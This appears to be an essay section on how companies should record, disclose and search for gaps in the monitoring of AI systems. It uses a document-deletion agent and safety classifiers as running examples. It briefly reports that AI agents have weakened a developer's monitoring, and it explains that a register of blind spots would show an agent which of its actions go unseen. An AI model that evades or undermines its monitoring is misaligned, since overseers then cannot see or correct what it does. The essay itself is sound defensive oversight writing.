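A company should stop or restrict a system if the monitoring that justified its approval is missing and the company has no adequate substitute. The severity of the possible harm matters more than the number of sessions. Anthropic's biological classifiers guard against conversations so rare and so harmful that reviewing a sample of any practical size could not replace them. Finding nothing dangerous in 3,000 unprotected conversations would still not rule out a rate of one dangerous conversation per thousand.

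The overnight service is less alarming, but its losses may be permanent, because by 12 October the backups of any file deleted before 28 September have expired. The company could keep the service running by having the agent move files to a holding folder overnight and letting customers approve the deletions in the morning. This would restore the protection that the missing classifier was supposed to provide.

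Stopping a system can itself cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping it immediately could be dangerous, and a controlled move to a safer state may be better. A hospital that abruptly switches off a diagnostic tool may have too few specialists to replace it. For systems like these, a company should work out a safe reduced mode in advance.

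A gap in monitoring might not trigger the duty to suspend a system under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, because a gap is not in itself evidence that the system is doing harm. Companies therefore need their own rule, and should agree on it before a gap appears, while no launch is at stake. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert could serve as a model. The document company might decide that any service whose sessions go unscored for 24 hours cannot delete files until the classifier is working again.

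### Registers that become paperwork

Critics of registers can point to many cases where the paperwork was complete but the danger remained. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. AI companies may be heading towards the same problem. According to IAPP, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but many cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

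The best protection against neglected entries is to make the register affect something people use. The document company could attach each record to every number that depends on it, so that managers see "5% of sessions not scored" beside the count on the dashboard. If the owner misses the review date, the dashboard could hide the number until someone completes the review. People who use the number would then complain if an entry was neglected.

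The company can also test whether the owners of register entries have control over the gaps they document. The Basel Committee recommends that supervisors make more use of fire drills, in which a bank has to produce risk data at short notice. An AI company could similarly pick an entry at random and give its owner an hour to show how many sessions are affected today and what the latest substitute check found.

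A register can also be too long. If it has 400 entries and most are trivial, readers are likely to miss the five that matter. A reasonable rule is to include a gap only if it could change a conclusion or a decision, and to list the most serious gaps first. Managers should not reward teams for having few entries, because the easiest way for a team to achieve that is to stop looking for gaps.

### Gaps that attackers could exploit

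A published list of blind spots can help people who want to misuse a system. If Anthropic had announced in January 2026 that its biological classifiers did not cover its contractors, anyone trying to evade the classifiers would have learned that they could do so by becoming a contractor. Anthropic closed the gap before disclosing it.

The usual answer is to show different readers different parts of the record. While a gap is open, the response team and a regulator or outside auditor bound by confidentiality could see the whole record. Affected customers could see the dates of the gap and what they should check. The public could see how much activity the gap affects and which claims have changed, but not which route is unprotected. The company could publish the cause once it has fixed the gap.

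The document company should correct its public claims immediately, even if it has to withhold the reason. It can announce that it no longer claims to detect every wrongful deletion within a day, without naming the overnight service. This tells attackers that a gap exists somewhere, but a serious attacker would probably assume that already. If the company left in place a claim it knows is unsupported, it would mislead every customer who relies on that claim.

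Companies can also use secrecy simply to avoid embarrassment, and a time limit makes this less tempting. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A company could set a similar limit for disclosing its own gaps, with extensions only if an outside reviewer agrees. The same reviewer could confirm that the public summary fairly reflects the full record.

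AI developers have another reason to restrict access to the register, because the systems they monitor may be able to read it. Agents at OpenAI have already weakened the company's monitoring, and an agent that could read the register would learn which of its actions nobody would see. Developers should therefore store the full register where their agents cannot reach it and keep it out of training data.

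### Gaps that nobody knows about

A register of blind spots can contain only the gaps that someone has found, and the worst gaps may be ones that nobody has found yet. A short register may mean that monitoring is good or that nobody has searched for gaps. Readers can't tell which unless the company also records its searches.

Those searches should be routine. Every month, the document company could reconcile its billing records with its classifier scores and send planted tests through a few random routes. After every incident, it should ask why monitoring did not catch the problem first. A new employee or a team from another department may also notice something that the people who built the monitoring take for granted.

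Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. Suppose one team finds eight gaps and another finds six, with four on both lists. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the teams have found ten different gaps, so about two have yet to be found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to look first in the places that are easiest to search.

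Past gaps can also justify a general allowance for undetected ones. Suppose the company found four gaps in the last two years, each of which hid 3% of sessions for ten weeks. Together they hid an average of about 1.2% of all sessions over the 104 weeks (4 × 3% × 10 / 104). If the dashboard reports 95% coverage today, a cautious manager might treat it as 94% at most, since the allowance is based only on the gaps that someone found.

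The register should therefore begin with an entry describing the search for gaps, because "no known gaps" is nearly meaningless unless readers know what was searched. From an entry such as "No known gaps on 1 December, after a search of 46 of our 52 routes", readers can see that six routes remain unchecked, and the owner knows to check those next.
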